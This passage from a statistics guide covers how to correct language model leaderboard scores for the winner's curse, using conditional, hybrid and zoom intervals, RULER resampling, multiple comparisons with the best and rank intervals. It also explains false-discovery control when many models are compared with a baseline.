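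Setting this to 0.5 and solving for μ gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Setting it to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. For a leader at 80% with a standard error of 2 points, the ordinary interval is 76.1% to 83.9%. The table shows how the corrected results depend on the runner-up. Its last column gives results for 20 models using a hybrid method explained below.

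| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 79.9% | 75.3–83.9% | 75.2–84.0% |
| 78% | 79.4% | 72.1–83.9% | 73.1–84.0% |
| 79% | 77.9% | 65.0–83.6% | 72.7–83.7% |
| 79.5% | 74.9% | 50.4–83.1% | 72.7–83.2% |

The conditional interval becomes very wide in a close race because a narrow win is weak evidence of how low the winner's true score might be. In the last row, when a model with a true score of 80% beats 79.5%, it wins by less than half a point 16% of the time. The figure is 49% for a model with a true score of 75% and 85% for one with 65%. A weak model would very rarely win, but when it did, it would usually win narrowly. The method uses only the cases in which this model won, so it cannot use the rarity of such wins to rule out low true scores. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that the average length of these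 intervals is infinite.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same problem in a conditional test of whether the winner beats a fixed baseline. To pass, the winner's p-value must be below 5% of the runner-up's. If the runner-up has a p-value of 0.01, the winner needs one below 0.0005, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 20 models would require only 0.0025. A strong runner-up makes the conditional test harder to pass, even though it isn't evidence against the winner.

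A lead counts for more when the models share some of their luck. By the general formula in *Inference on Winners*, if all the errors have correlation ρ, a lead affects the conditional interval as much as a lead 1/(1 − ρ) times as large would with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a two-point lead, so the interval is the one in the table's 78% row instead of its 79% row.

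### Hybrid and zoom intervals

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid interval as the default. It takes two steps:

1. Calculate intervals wide enough to contain every model's true score at once 99.5% of the time.
2. Apply the conditional method, but consider only true scores for the leader inside its wide interval, and adjust the confidence level slightly to allow for the 0.5% risk in step 1.

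With 20 independent models, the first step limits the leader's true score to between 72.7% and 87.3%, so the hybrid interval cannot extend down to 50%. In the neighborhood data, conditional intervals averaged about 20 percentile points long, compared with 3 to 4 for hybrid intervals and about 1 for uncorrected ones.

The drawback of a hybrid interval is a weaker guarantee. A conditional interval contains the model's true score in 95% of the cases where that particular model wins. A hybrid interval contains the winner's true score at least 95% of the time averaged over all the models that might have won, but it may do worse for some of them. This is enough for a buyer who always picks the top-ranked model.

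If there is a clear winner, the correction almost disappears. Andrews and colleagues reanalyzed JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. The best site, in San Jose, raised earnings over two years by an estimated $6,547, and the next best by $2,093. The hybrid estimate for San Jose was $6,545. Yet when the government copied the program at 12 other sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. The winner's curse could not explain such a large drop, so the program probably depended on something specific to San Jose, such as its links with local employers.

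Conditional and hybrid methods require knowledge of how the models' errors are correlated. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, consider this hard to establish for leaderboards because models share test items or compete in the same battles. Their zoom correction works under any correlation. It starts from intervals that cover all the models at once, then reduces the allowance for models too far behind to have won. On Chatbot Arena data at the 90% level, it left six models that might have the highest win rate, while a full correction left nine.

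The zoom correction improves less on the Bonferroni interval when the models' scores are close together. With 20 models and a standard error of 2 points, the Bonferroni interval extends 6 points either side of the leader's score. Zrnic and Fithian's formulas improve its lower end only if some model is more than 24 points behind the leader, and its upper end only if some model is more than 12 points behind.

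*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that adds a little randomness to the choice of winner. This shortens the intervals while selecting nearly as well as taking the top scores. The paper lists leaderboards among the method's uses, but the organizer must randomize before announcing a winner, so the method can't correct a ranking already published. Xu and colleagues correct the winning score by resampling the tasks. A developer can also avoid the bias from picking the top score by holding some tasks back for a second test.

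### Five funds chosen from 371

The same conditional approach works when researchers select everything that passes a threshold. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, applied it to 371 US "fixed income" funds with complete monthly returns from 2000 to April 2024. They used the Holm procedure, which here limits the chance of even one false pick to 10%, and selected five funds with positive alphas. They then corrected each fund's alpha to account for the selection of all five.

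| Fund | Alpha before, % a month | 90% interval before | Alpha after, % a month | 90% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEIX | 0.399 | 0.13 to 0.66 | 0.397 | 0.19 to 0.57 |
| AMECX | 0.509 | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.495 | 0.17 to 0.71 |
| FKINX | 0.528 | 0.08 to 0.97 | 0.477 | −0.15 to 0.81 |
| NOIEX | 0.481 | 0.14 to 0.82 | 0.474 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| VWINX | 0.435 | 0.13 to 0.74 | 0.430 | 0.17 to 0.63 |

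Correcting for the winner's curse lowered four of the five alphas by less than 3%, even though the funds were selected from 371. These four were so far above the selection threshold that they would probably have passed without much luck. FKINX had the highest alpha, which fell by 10%. Its alpha was also the noisiest, and its original interval implies a t-statistic of about 4.3, the lowest of the five. After the correction, its interval includes zero. Most of the other intervals became narrower, because the original ones allowed for 371 funds at once and the corrected ones for only five.

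The correction removes luck in the selection, but it can't show that the managers were skilled. All five risk factors in the regression are returns on shares. If a fund earned a steady premium for holding bonds, the regression would count that premium as alpha. Dropping funds with missing data also favors those that survived for 24 years.

When errors are correlated, a conditional correction can raise an estimate. Dzemski and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which a charity offered to match donations. The effect on money received was significant when the match was included but not when it was excluded. The errors in these two estimates were closely correlated, so the second one's lack of significance suggested that bad luck had pushed both down. Conditioning on both facts raised the first estimate from 0.255 to 0.534 standard deviations, while conditioning only on the significant results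 left it at 0.254. A benchmark analysis that uses this method therefore needs to state exactly which results it conditions on.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it promises | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve shrinkage | Comparable models with bell-shaped true scores | Estimates that are right on average across such models | The leader is a real outlier, or the field is badly chosen |
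| Tweedie's formula | Many comparable models | The same without a bell curve | Few models score near the top |
| Conditional inference | Normal errors with known correlations | 95% coverage whenever this model wins | The runner-up is close, so the estimate can be far too low |
| Hybrid inference | Normal errors with known correlations | 95% coverage averaged over possible winners | Someone needs a guarantee for one particular winner |
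| Zoom correction | A limit on the size of each model's errors | The same coverage under any correlation | Readers take a wide interval in a crowded field as evidence of a weak leader |

Shrinkage is usually the best choice for planning, because a buyer needs one realistic figure and can check how much it changes under different definitions of the field. For a public claim about the leader's true score, a hybrid interval is safer if the correlations are known, and a zoom interval is safer if they are not. None of these methods can fully correct for tries missing from the data. If a hidden variant had scored 79.8%, it would have been the real runner-up, and including it would have made the conditional interval much wider.

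## Resampling the tasks to see which models could have come first

Shrinkage needs a well-chosen set of comparable models, and hybrid intervals need known error correlations. Xu and colleagues avoid both requirements by resampling a benchmark's tasks to imitate new versions of it. Their method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), estimates how much luck has raised the score at each leaderboard position and how easily the order could have been different.

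### How RULER works

RULER is a variant of the bootstrap:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per model, showing each model's result on each task.
2. Draw m rows at random, where m is smaller than the number of tasks, N. The same row can come up more than once. Xu and colleagues use m = N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
3. Score all the models on the drawn tasks and rank them.
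4. For each place k, take the model that came kth in this draw. Subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and average the differences for each place.
6. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.

As a formula:

estimated luck at place k = √(m/N) × average of (score in the draw − score on the full benchmark)

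Each model's score on the full benchmark stands in for its true score. A model that comes first in a draw has usually scored higher on the drawn tasks than on the full benchmark, and this excess, which mimics the winner's curse, is used to estimate the luck in the published score. Subtracting that estimate from the published score gives the adjusted score. Each row contains every model's result, so models that tend to pass and fail the same tasks still do so in the draws, and there is no need to estimate the correlation between their errors.

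The same draws show how certain each model's rank is. A model's rank probabilities are the shares of draws in which it came first, second and so on. Its 80% rank interval leaves out roughly the best and worst tenths of its ranks. Xu and colleagues form tiers by starting with the top model and working down the leaderboard. Each model joins the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the tier's members. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

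### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. Suppose two models are equally good and one leads by luck. Every resample comes from the tasks that produced this lead, so the leader wins most of the resamples and the models look less evenly matched than they are. Drawing fewer tasks makes each resample noisier, so the lucky lead has less effect on which model wins.

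If two models are equally good and their luck is normally distributed, the method's estimate of the winner's excess averages 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true value. The leader wins a share of 1/2 + arctan(√(m/N))/π of the draws, but would have a 50% chance of winning on a new set of tasks.

| Tasks drawn out of 500 | Share of the winner's excess found | Draws won by the leader, on average |
|---|---|---|
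| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 71% | 75% |
| 268 | 81% | 70% |
| 41 | 96% | 59% |
| 12 | 99% | 55% |

With 268 tasks, the method is still too confident in the leader, though less so than the ordinary bootstrap.

The overconfidence also occurs with more competitors. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, considered five equal competitors, one of which was lucky by one standard error. Its average rank should be 3, but the ordinary bootstrap gives 1.95 and understates how much the rank varies. They also ranked 75 Australian secondary schools by exam results. Drawing only 35.5% of each school's exams made the rank intervals 58% longer on average, and the widest interval covered 81% of the possible ranks.

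Small draws, by contrast, hide real differences between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model almost always wins, so its score is inflated by less than 0.01 points. With 268 tasks per draw, it won 96.9% of the draws and the method subtracted 0.18 points from its score. With 41 tasks, it won only 80.8% and the method subtracted 0.82 points. Hall and Miller showed that smaller draws give the right rank probabilities when the gaps between models are tiny or large compared with the noise, but can fail for gaps in between.

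Xu and colleagues prove that their correction removes the main part of the bias and that their tiers become correct as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. It also requires m to become a negligible share of N, but with m = N^0.9, m is still a tenth of N at ten billion tasks. The case for using the method on real benchmarks therefore depends on its performance in tests.

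### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

An entry on SWE-bench Verified combines a language model with agent software that lets it read and edit code. Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from the results of the 173 entries on the leaderboard as of February 27, 2026.

| Place | Entry | Score | Estimated luck (points) | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1–6 |
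| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 0.60 | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.69 | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Three tied entries | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The correction lowers the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The estimated correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, but Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place because the leaders are tied. The leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry, which solved only two fewer tasks, came first in 26.4%.

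Thirteen entries share the top tier, but most are not serious candidates for first place. The top three ranked first in 86% of the draws, and the other 170 entries shared the remaining 14%. The two entries tied for ninth have rank intervals of 5–21, so they finished in the top four in less than a tenth of the draws. They are in the top tier because the rank intervals of all 13 entries include sixth place.

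The size of the tier also depends on the interval: it has 15 entries with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. It shrinks to four in a test that resamples all the tasks from each code repository as a group. That test does not use smaller draws, which may explain part of the change, and 12 repositories are too few for a reliable result. The estimated luck for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

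In 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points of luck estimated for the 2026 leaders. This is a reason to be cautious about small records, but luck had also raised each earlier record, so only a paired comparison can show whether a particular record was a real improvement.

### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks and estimated that luck had raised the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The estimate exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and 12 of the 14 had more than one entry in the top tier. The table shows the three smallest and three largest estimates, with SWE-bench Verified for comparison.

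| Benchmark | Snapshot | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated luck (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | August 2024 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | April 2025 | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.12 | 1 |
| Tau2 Telecom | April 2026 | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
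| Tau2 Retail | April 2026 | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | April 2026 | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | April 2025 | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest estimates come from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. LiveBench's instruction-following test also had 81 models, 19 of them close enough to share the top tier. WildBench has the most tasks of the 14 benchmarks, and an AI judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. Graded scores usually vary less from task to task than pass/fail results with the same average, which reduces the noise further. WildBench's top two models still could not be separated, which shows that the order can be uncertain even when the scores are accurate.

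The other two estimates are small for a different reason. The leaders of Tau2 Telecom, a customer-service test, and of the pooled LiveBench ranking were far enough ahead to win 94.3% and 99.0% of the draws, so luck had little chance to decide first place. The Telecom estimate is fragile, though. It rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when Xu and colleagues resampled related tasks together, but there were only three groups of tasks, so the increase is no more than a warning.

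The estimates also depend on m. Xu and colleagues tried six choices from N^0.4 to N^0.9, and the standard choice, N^0.9, gave the lowest estimate on all 14 benchmarks. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, drawing 12 tasks instead of 268 raised the estimate from 1.12 to 1.91 points. On the pooled LiveBench ranking, the estimate rose from 0.12 to 2.58 points, but smaller draws are known to overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In simulations, errors with N^0.9 were within 8% of those with the best choice unless all the models were equal. With 100 equal models, they were about 50% larger.

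### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on held-out tasks. They split each benchmark into random halves, ranked the models and estimated the luck on one half, and scored the same models on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Before the correction, the top model's score in the first half differed from its score in the second by 2.38 points on average across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced this to 0.73 points. Both figures are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because scores on half the tasks are about 1.4 times as noisy.

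The correction worked less well on some benchmarks than the average suggests. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it reduced the error from 7.83 to 3.22 points, leaving much of the luck in place. On Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench ranking, it overshot and increased the error at first place. These are the two benchmarks with clear leaders, so there was little luck to remove.

The second test used simulated benchmarks with known true scores. Xu and colleagues took a statistical model with an ability for each entry and a difficulty for each task, fitted it to SWE-bench Verified, and used it to generate 100 artificial leaderboards. They compared RULER with three other corrections, described below the table.

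| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score (points) | Typical error (root mean square, points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER, smaller draws | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting repeatedly picks the winner on half the tasks, measures how far that model's score drops on the other half, and scales the drop to the full benchmark. Its average error was almost zero, but its corrections varied more from one leaderboard to another, so its typical error was larger than RULER's. All four corrections left a typical error of at least 1.5 points. They remove the average benefit of coming first but can't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

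Empirical Bayes did badly, but Xu and colleagues tested a weak version of it. They shrank each score toward the distribution of all 173 entries, many of them far below the top. As in the earlier whole-board example, such a wide spread makes luck look small, and the method lowered the winner's score by only 0.32 points. We can't tell from this comparison how shrinkage within a field of close contenders would have done.

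Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The correction can leave some bias or overshoot when the models' true differences are about as large as the noise. It starts from one fixed set of answers and grades, so it does not measure how the results would change if the models answered again or a judge regraded their answers. It also cannot correct for leaked tasks, tuning to the test or developers publishing only their best results.

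### A set that contains the best model

A RULER tier groups models that are hard to rank using the benchmark. Statisticians use Multiple Comparisons with the Best (MCB) to find which models could be the best. Jason Hsu developed it in the 1980s, beginning with *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* (1981). In 1965, Gupta had published the first procedure for choosing a set that contains the best option, according to Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020).

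For each model, MCB estimates the following difference:

distance from the best = model's true score − highest true score among the other models

Only a model that is strictly better than all the others has a positive distance. MCB gives every model a confidence interval for its distance and rules out any whose interval does not extend above zero. Hsu explains in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* that the upper ends of the intervals determine which models could be the best.

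With task-level results, one way to construct the set is as follows:

1. Calculate each model's paired difference from every rival, with its standard error.
2. Redraw the tasks many times. In each draw, record how far luck alone moved each rival ahead of the model, in standard errors, and keep the largest value.
3. Find the allowance that this largest value exceeds in only 5% of the draws.
4. Keep the model in the set unless a rival leads it by more than the allowance.

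The best model drops out only if some rival leads it by more than its allowance. No rival is truly better, so a lead that large could come only from luck, and this happens at most about 5% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap is good enough here because step 2 uses it to measure the noise in score differences, not to estimate the probability of each rank.

In the example of 20 models that each have a true score of 75% on 500 tasks, with an error correlation of 0.7, the paired standard error is 1.5 points. The allowance is 2.63 standard errors, so the set of models that could have come first includes every model within 3.9 points of the leader. Luck alone typically separates first and last place by about four points, so the set would usually contain nearly all 20 models. The statistics software company Minitab says MCB gives tighter intervals than comparing every pair. In this example, Tukey's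 method for all 190 pairs would need a gap of 5.3 points to tell two models apart.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applied MCB to data modeled on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. When the study redrew the prompts, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0–58% of the time, depending on the data. MCB sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they included 8 to 35 models.

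These percentages show that first place is weak evidence of being the best, but not that choosing the winner is a large mistake, because a winner 0.01 points worse than the best model counts as wrong, just like one five points worse. The set sizes are more useful to a buyer because they show how many alternatives the benchmark does not rule out.

The number of models that could have come first also depends on the measure. Zrnic and Fithian found six candidates for the highest win rate in Chatbot Arena data, but in the same data they could identify a single best model by Bradley–Terry score, which accounts for the strength of each opponent.

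### Confidence intervals for every rank

A buyer may want to know whether the fifth-placed model could really be second or twentieth. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, answer this by counting clear differences. They calculate confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs, wide enough that all of them are right at once 95% of the time. A model's rank interval then runs from:

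1 + number of models clearly better

to:

total number of models − number of models clearly worse

One example ranks five US areas by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton came third. Linton was clearly better than Trenton and Albany clearly worse, but the data could not separate Trenton from Gordon or Jordan, so Trenton's rank interval is 2 to 4. The R package *csranks* (2024) calculates these intervals.

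These intervals look like RULER's but have different guarantees. A RULER interval gives the ranks a model held in most of the draws, and Xu and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to contain the true rank. Mogstad and colleagues prove that intervals from ordinary bootstrapped ranks can fail badly when models are tied. They define a model's true rank as one plus the number of models that are truly better, so 20 equal models all have rank 1. If one of those models happened to score in the middle of the board, its bootstrap interval would probably exclude rank 1. As more models tie, the chance that such an interval contains the true rank falls toward zero.

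Anyone who chooses a model after seeing the ranking needs intervals that are all correct at once. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that intervals with 95% coverage for each model separately do not guarantee this. Intervals that do are usually wider, and they guarantee more than a buyer needs if only first place matters.

Large fields can make rank intervals almost useless. Mogstad and colleagues found fairly narrow intervals for the 50 most populous US areas, but much less informative ones when they included all areas or divided the country into smaller ones. In one experiment, researchers had helped Seattle-area families move to neighborhoods in the top third by estimated upward mobility. Mogstad and colleagues could not show that these neighborhoods were truly better than the rest, so the families may have moved based on a ranking that was mostly noise.

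All these methods assume that evaluators calculate the intervals once, after a planned number of tasks. But evaluators often watch the results come in and stop when the order looks clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equal models and checked 95% rank intervals 200 times during each evaluation. In 30–51% of runs, depending on the method, at least one check produced a false claim.

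Khosravi and Huo propose rank intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets part of it on model A outscoring model B on the next task. If A is not truly better, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. To cover all the models at once, Khosravi and Huo consider every possible order. They reject an order when the gamblers whose bets contradict it have at least $20 on average, and report only what is true in all the remaining orders.

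With this method, an evaluator can stop testing a model as soon as its place is clear enough. The evaluator must fix the list of models in advance and give them the tasks in random order. Unlike RULER's tiers, Khosravi and Huo's tiers also guarantee a limit on how high a model's true rank can be. A model in the third tier has at least two models clearly above it, so its true rank is third or lower.

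### Choosing from a crowded top tier

Models in the same tier may still differ in quality. For this reason, *What Comes Next?* (2026), which ranks 32 systems that continue stories in several media, doesn't group them into tiers. Its top two systems differ by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05, so the data don't establish which is better. The study instead compares groups chosen before the ranks were examined. All 12 systems built on three large language models beat each of the other 20, even after a correction for testing all 496 pairs.

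When many models remain, a buyer should first ask how much worse than the best model its choice could be. The lower end of an MCB interval gives a limit. In the 20-model example, at 95% confidence, a leader tied with the runner-up could be at most 3.9 points worse than the best model, and a cheaper model two points behind could be at most 5.9 points worse. The likely loss is much smaller. If the buyer can tolerate the worst case, price, speed and data protection are better reasons to choose a model than a few tenths of a point. Otherwise, the buyer should test the few models that meet its needs on price, speed and data protection, using fresh tasks, preferably from its own work.

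A long list may also contain fewer different models than it seems to. On SWE-bench Verified, three of the top seven entries used Claude 4.5 Opus with different agent software. A company that has its own agent software should compare models using that software, because the leaderboard mixes the effects of the model and the agent software.

Companies with varied work may not need a single winner. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages and proposes small portfolios of models instead of one global ranking. A buyer can split benchmark results by language or type of task to see whether different models suit different jobs. But each part contains fewer tasks, so luck affects which model wins it more than it affects which model wins overall. The buyer should therefore calculate a new MCB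 set for each part before assigning work to different models.

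## Estimating how many models truly beat a baseline

A company that wants to know which of 200 models would improve on the one it already uses must run 200 tests, and each could produce a false claim by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Even with only four models, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

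### Avoiding any false claim or limiting their share

With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. This keeps the chance of making even one false claim at or below 5%. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction reduced that chance from 19% to 4%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes finds more models that beat the baseline. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

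The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings. For a limit of q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the rth smallest with r × q/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept it along with all the smaller ones.

If none of the m models differed from the baseline, about m × t of their p-values would fall below a cutoff t by luck. A cutoff of r × q/m would therefore produce about r × q lucky findings, a share q of the r accepted.

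Suppose we compare ten models with a baseline at the 5% level. The six smallest p-values are in the table, and the other four are 0.09, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.81.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
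| 4 | 0.0220 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |

Six models pass without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth model's p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the model still passes because the fifth model's p-value is within its own limit.

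The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which accepts only one model here, works under any correlation between the tests. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.9 for 200.

The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on how the results will be used. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) covers trials that compare several treatments with one control group. It suggests guarding against any false claim when the aim is to find a single best treatment, and limiting the share of false claims when the aim is to find several effective treatments or a further trial will follow. By the same reasoning, a developer advertising one model as better than a rival should use Holm, while a buyer shortlisting models for further tests can use Benjamini–Hochberg.

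Researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in language model studies. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which tests ways to make models less inclined to agree with users, reports that 77 of its 166 tests pass the procedure at the 5% level. About four of those 77 could be false, but the procedure doesn't show which.

### Applying the fund method to 200 models

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of false findings but does not estimate how many models are truly better. The method that Barras and colleagues used for funds does estimate this number. It first estimates the null share, π0, which here is the proportion of models with the same true score as the baseline.

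Suppose that 70 of the 200 models have two-sided p-values above 0.5. Models equal to the baseline should have p-values above 0.5 half the time, so there should be about 140 of them:

π0 ≈ (70/200)/(1 − 0.5) = 70%

In a two-sided test at the 10% level, 5% of these 140 models will look better than the baseline by luck:

lucky winners = 140 × 0.05 = 7

If 25 models look better than the baseline, about 18 truly are and about 7, or 28%, are false positives. By this estimate, 60 models in total differ from the baseline. The other 42 are either worse than the baseline or better by too little for the test to detect.

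Knowing the null share, π0, also lets an evaluator run Benjamini–Hochberg at a less strict level. If π0 is 70%, the evaluator can use 5%/0.7, or 7.1%, and still keep the false discovery rate at 5% when the tests are independent. Wason and Robertson warn that a sensible value for π0 is hard to find, because treatments in past trials may not resemble the new ones. Older models may also differ from the ones being tested.

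### When the baseline is unlucky

The fund method works best when luck is mostly independent from one comparison to the next. In a comparison with a baseline, the error is the model's luck minus the baseline's. If the luck of each model, including the baseline, is independent with variance σ², each difference has variance 2σ², and any two differences have covariance σ² because they share the baseline's luck. Their correlation is therefore one half. It is also one half if all the models' errors, including the baseline's, have the same variance and are equally correlated with each other, because the luck they have in common cancels.

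An unlucky baseline makes all 200 models look better at once. Suppose that none of them truly differs from it. In a two-sided test at the 10% level, an average of ten will still look better, as the formula predicts, but the number varies widely. If the baseline has neither good nor bad luck, about two models will look better. One time in 20, the baseline will be so unlucky that about 50 or more will. Getting 25 or more apparent winners, as in the example, would be almost impossible if the models' results against the baseline were independent, but with a shared baseline it would happen about one time in eight.

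The estimate of π0 does not correct for this. Suppose no model is truly better than the baseline, but the baseline scores two standard errors too low, counting only the luck it does not share with the other models. About 74 models will look better, and only 29 will have p-values above 0.5. The estimate of π0 will then be 29%, which implies that 71 models are truly better.

Geneticists have the same problem because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. Lu and Perkins (2007), in *Re-sampling strategy to improve the estimation of number of null hypotheses*, resampled one breast-cancer dataset 200 times and got estimates of π0 ranging from 36% to 83%.

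An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck on the baseline's score by running the baseline more often and averaging the results. If all the luck came from sampling answers, averaging ten runs would cut the correlation between comparisons from 1/2 to 1/11. But extra runs don't help if the benchmark's tasks happen to suit the baseline badly.

Resampling can measure the luck that remains. The evaluator can run the Fama–French test with tasks in place of months, then compare how many models appear to beat the baseline in the actual results and in the luck-only draws, which include the effect of the shared baseline. *Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations* (Komiyama, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of resampling into a procedure that limits the false discovery rate when results are correlated.

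Another remedy is to use the results themselves to estimate how much they would vary by luck alone. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) explains that correlation can make the test statistics of unaffected genes more or less spread out than theory predicts. It therefore fits a bell curve to the middle of their histogram and looks for genes that stand out from it. In one HIV dataset, this flagged 151 genes, only 20 of which were flagged using the theoretical curve. With models, if bad luck lowered the baseline's score, the fitted curve would shift and correct for it. But the curve would also shift if most models really were slightly better than the baseline, so the method shows which models stand out from the others, not which ones beat the baseline.

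### Can Benjamini–Hochberg cope with correlation?

Benjamini–Hochberg is less sensitive to a shared baseline than the estimate of π0 is. Its guarantee holds for independent tests, and also for one-sided tests with normal errors if no two errors are negatively correlated. One-sided comparisons with the same baseline usually meet this condition.

Statisticians believed for about 20 years that the guarantee held for two-sided tests under any correlation. Dobriban (*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the false discovery rate is above 1.04% despite a 1% limit. Lei (*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, 2026) then constructed worse cases, in which a single source of shared luck raises the rate to almost 6.3% under a 5% limit and almost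 12.1% under a 10% limit. A shared baseline is also a single source of luck, but Lei chose how strongly the source in these cases affected each test to raise the rate as much as possible.

These excesses are small. A bigger practical problem is that false findings tend to occur together. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to thousands of biological datasets with no real effects. In their main tests at the 5% level, more than 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the method guarantees, but in some of the rest up to 20% of the measured features appeared to differ. In real data on metabolites, small molecules in the body, the figure sometimes reached about 85%. A long list of models that appear to beat the baseline therefore doesn't prove that any of them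 is better.

Model families make this clumping worse. Suppose 40 of the 200 models are versions of one open model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the baseline's. By Yang and Chen's formula for hidden variants, their leads over the baseline also have a correlation of 0.9. If the tasks happen to suit the parent model, most of the family can pass together, and their results provide little more evidence than one model's would. It is safer to report how many families contain a better model, or to test one model per family, chosen before seeing the scores.

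### Few models are exactly equal

In Berk and Green's theory, zero alpha is a plausible equilibrium for funds because new money erodes a successful fund's advantage. No similar process moves models toward a baseline's true score, and two separately trained models will almost never have exactly the same one. Apart from copies and barely altered versions of the baseline, the share of models exactly as good as the baseline (the null share) may be close to zero.

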